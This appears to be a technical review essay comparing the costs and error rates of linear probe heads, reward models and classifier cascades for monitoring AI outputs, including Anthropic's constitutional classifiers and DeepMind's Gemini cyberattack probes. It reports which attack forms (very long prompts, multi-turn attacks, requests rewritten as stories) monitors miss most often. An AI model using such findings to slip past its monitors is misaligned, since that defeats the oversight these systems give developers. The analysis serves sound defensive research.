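Labels for training a small head can cost far more than the computation the head saves. If $2 buys 10¹⁸ operations, roughly an hour on a high-end GPU, then scoring a 500-token response with an 8-billion-parameter reward model costs about $0.000016. A published reward model needs no new labels, so a head that does need them is cheaper only if it scores enough responses for the savings to exceed the cost of labelling.

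Ni and colleagues give two prices for DeepSeek-R1's labels. At the lower price, 0.6 cents each, 48,000 labels cost $288, which the head saves after scoring 18 million responses. If people produce the labels instead, taking three minutes for each and earning $30 an hour, the labels cost $72,000, and the head has to score 4.5 billion responses to save that much. When a program can check the answers, labels cost almost nothing, so the head recovers their cost almost immediately.

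Some tasks need fewer labels. Kramár and colleagues trained their heads to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using 3,175 prompts. Labelling those prompts would cost under $5,000, even at $1.50 per label. But the team also needed tens of thousands of other prompts to set thresholds and measure errors, and cybersecurity experts had to judge the difficult ones.

The cost of adapting the head to a new policy depends on what the labels describe. Labels for whether a user's prompt asks for an attack stay valid when the policy changes, so a team can run the labelled prompts through the new model and refit the head. This takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or $1.60, for 49 million tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model. Labels for the correctness of answers can be reused in the same way, but they describe the old policy's mistakes. The team would need new labels to find out whether the new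 policy makes different ones.

### False alarms and human review

When people review the flagged responses, their time can cost far more than computation. Suppose a system writes a million 500-token responses a day, of which 1,000 are bad. An 8-billion-parameter reward model flags 90% of the bad responses and 1% of the good ones, while a head flags 80% of the bad and 5% of the good. Each review takes three minutes, and the two scorers make independent errors.

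| Set-up | Added computation, relative to generation | Bad responses found | False alarms | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on a random 1% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 5 |
| Head on everything | 0.003% | 800 | 49,950 | 2,538 |
| Reward model on everything | 100% | 900 | 9,990 | 545 |
| Head on everything, reward model on what it flags | 5% | 720 | 500 | 61 |

At the prices above, running the reward model on everything costs $16 a day. Each false alarm costs $1.50 in reviewers' time, so the reward model covers its cost if it avoids 11 false alarms a day. Using the head alone saves $16 a day on computation but adds about $60,000 in reviews.

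The combination needs far less review than either scorer alone, but it misses 280 bad responses, while the reward model alone misses 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on $D$, the harm from each miss. The combination also works less well if the scorers make the same mistakes, because the reward model would then also flag more of the head's false alarms.

This calculation does not apply to best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, where nobody reviews individual responses. In both, computation is a larger share of the cost, and errors lead to worse answers or a worse policy.

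### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published results for such combinations. Their systems detect misuse, not incorrect answers, so their costs are more relevant to reward modelling than their error rates.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to only about 19 refusals.

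In the version from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a linear head uses the hidden states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scores the exchange too. The final score weights the head at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

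| System | Computation | Production traffic refused (%) | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Smaller classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Linear head, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 in 198,000 |

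The last system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the second. A newer classifier and more efficient software had already reduced computation by a factor of three, and the head accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. This is close to the expected reduction, since the head sent only 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier in a month-long trial.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7%. The combined compute of the policy and its monitor therefore falls by about 18%, a smaller proportional saving than for the monitor alone.

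The larger classifier is essential to the low refusal rate, since the system refused fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the head sent on. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final rate of 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, but their three earlier systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%, so adding the head did not clearly improve on those. The 0.05% includes any justified refusals, so the false-alarm rate is unknown but can be no higher than 0.05%.

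The attack results suggest that the large reduction in computation did not make the system much easier to attack, but they do not show that adding the head made it safer. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, so finding one is not surprising.

In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the head alone let about 1.4% succeed. It did better than the smaller classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results by averaging the scores of the head and the larger classifier.

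### Google DeepMind's heads for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained heads to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They estimate that monitoring every prompt with an equally capable language model could double the cost of the service, and that a head costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as that monitor. Their results informed Google's use of heads in the public version of Gemini.

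The next table gives error rates in per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge, the selected head, and a linear head on the average hidden state.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected head | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
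| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1 | 3.0 | 99.1 |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7 | 42.5 | 47.6 |

The linear head fails on long prompts because averaging dilutes the signal. A 100-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average. The selected head scores windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't lower it. The head learned to do this from short prompts alone, which avoided the 22-fold increase in training cost.

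Even the selected head wrongly flags 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts, against 3,000 for Gemini, and misses twice as many of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues report weighted error rates of 2.64% for the head and 2.04% for Gemini. They say they weight a missed attack at 5 and a false alarm on ordinary traffic at 50. However, the published error rates reproduce their averages only if a missed attack is weighted at 2. With a weight of 5, the averages would be about 4.2% for the head and 3.1% for Gemini, a wider gap.

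Combining the head with Gemini gave the lowest error. The combined system uses the head's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the rest of the prompts to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues give the share sent to Gemini as 8% in one passage and about 3% in another. If those prompts are of typical length, this would reduce Gemini's cost by a factor of 12 or 33. They also say that a combined system can beat Gemini alone at a fiftieth of the cost, presumably with different thresholds. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

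### Reasoning only when uncertain

A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, can save computation without a head on hidden states. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model give several quick answers first. If at least 80% agree, the model returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several longer lines of reasoning, and a small trained scorer picks the best.

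If the model gives $M$ quick answers of $s$ tokens and settles a share $p$ of cases that way, and otherwise writes $K$ lines of reasoning of $\ell$ tokens each, the average number of tokens is

$$Ms + (1-p)K\ell.$$

Xue and colleagues report that about 58% of benchmark samples needed no long reasoning. If a model gives every sample 5 quick answers of 20 tokens, and gives the other 42% another 5 long answers of 500 tokens, it uses an average of 1,150 tokens per sample. That is 54% fewer than the 2,500 used by a model that always reasons at length. If both models wrote one long answer instead of 5, the saving would fall to 38%, because the quick answers would make up more of the total.

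Agreement is an imperfect sign that a case is easy. With two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses at random five times will give the same verdict at least four times in 37.5% of cases. A judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses, will also give consistent verdicts, and so will skip the reasoning that might have corrected the bias.

The reasoning also has to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1% on a set of chat, mathematics, code and safety comparisons, the same as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which scores a response in one pass without generating any reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 76.4%.

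Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* for putting more compute into scoring. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare attempts at computer tasks. Repeating each evaluation 16 times raised pairwise accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging over the probabilities of 20 possible scores, which needs no additional runs, raised it from 73.1% to 77.5%. The test used only 200 attempts, so the exact gains are uncertain, but averaging over scores helped at least as much as repeating evaluations.

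They also reduced the number of comparisons needed to find the best of $N$ candidates. Each candidate is first compared with two others, and the $k$ leaders then face all the rest, for a total of

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. With 64 candidates and 4 leaders, that is 310, compared with 2,016 for every possible pair.

### What cheap scoring makes possible

The best argument for small heads is that they can score every response. A developer who can check only a random 1% of responses will miss any given dangerous one 99% of the time. In the example of a million responses a day, the head found 800 of the 1,000 bad ones, while the reward model found 9 in its 1% sample. A head can also score while the policy is still writing, early enough to stop the response.

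Coverage does not improve the labels, though. If labellers consistently overlook a certain kind of flaw, the head will learn to accept it in every response. Anthropic and Google could define what their heads should detect, and experts can usually recognise a request for help with an attack. But even experts may be unable to tell whether a long proof or a large piece of software produced by the policy is right. A head trained on their judgements would take little compute to run, but it would not solve this problem.

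### Independence from the policy

A head that reads the policy's hidden states depends on the model it is supposed to check. If the policy can't detect an error in an answer, those states may contain no sign of it, as probably happened in Villuri and colleagues' longer grid tasks. A more capable model could still find the error in the text.

There is some evidence that heads still add something to a separate model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the head's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. This helps explain why combining the head with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The result shows that their errors differed on recorded attacks, but it doesn't show that the head would still work if training had changed the policy's hidden states. Prasad and colleagues avoided that risk by using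 a frozen copy.

The labels may not be independent either. In these tests, the head used the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 and was trained on scores from a classifier built from the same model, so any blind spot of Claude Sonnet 4 could affect both the head and its labels. The head did about as well when trained on labels from Anthropic's synthetic data instead, so it did not need the classifier's scores.

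### Access for outsiders

Auditors, regulators and customers usually cannot see the hidden states of a commercial model. Guo and colleagues suggest that SWIFT is well suited to the companies that run such models. An outsider can still train a head on an open model's hidden states, but this loses the saving in computation and does not show what the original policy computed.

The developer could instead publish the head's score for each response. An outsider would then have to trust that the scores came from the stated head and that the developer had not changed the threshold or left out responses. A text-based reward model takes more compute to run, but an outsider can use it on any response they can read, and can check the result without the developer's help.
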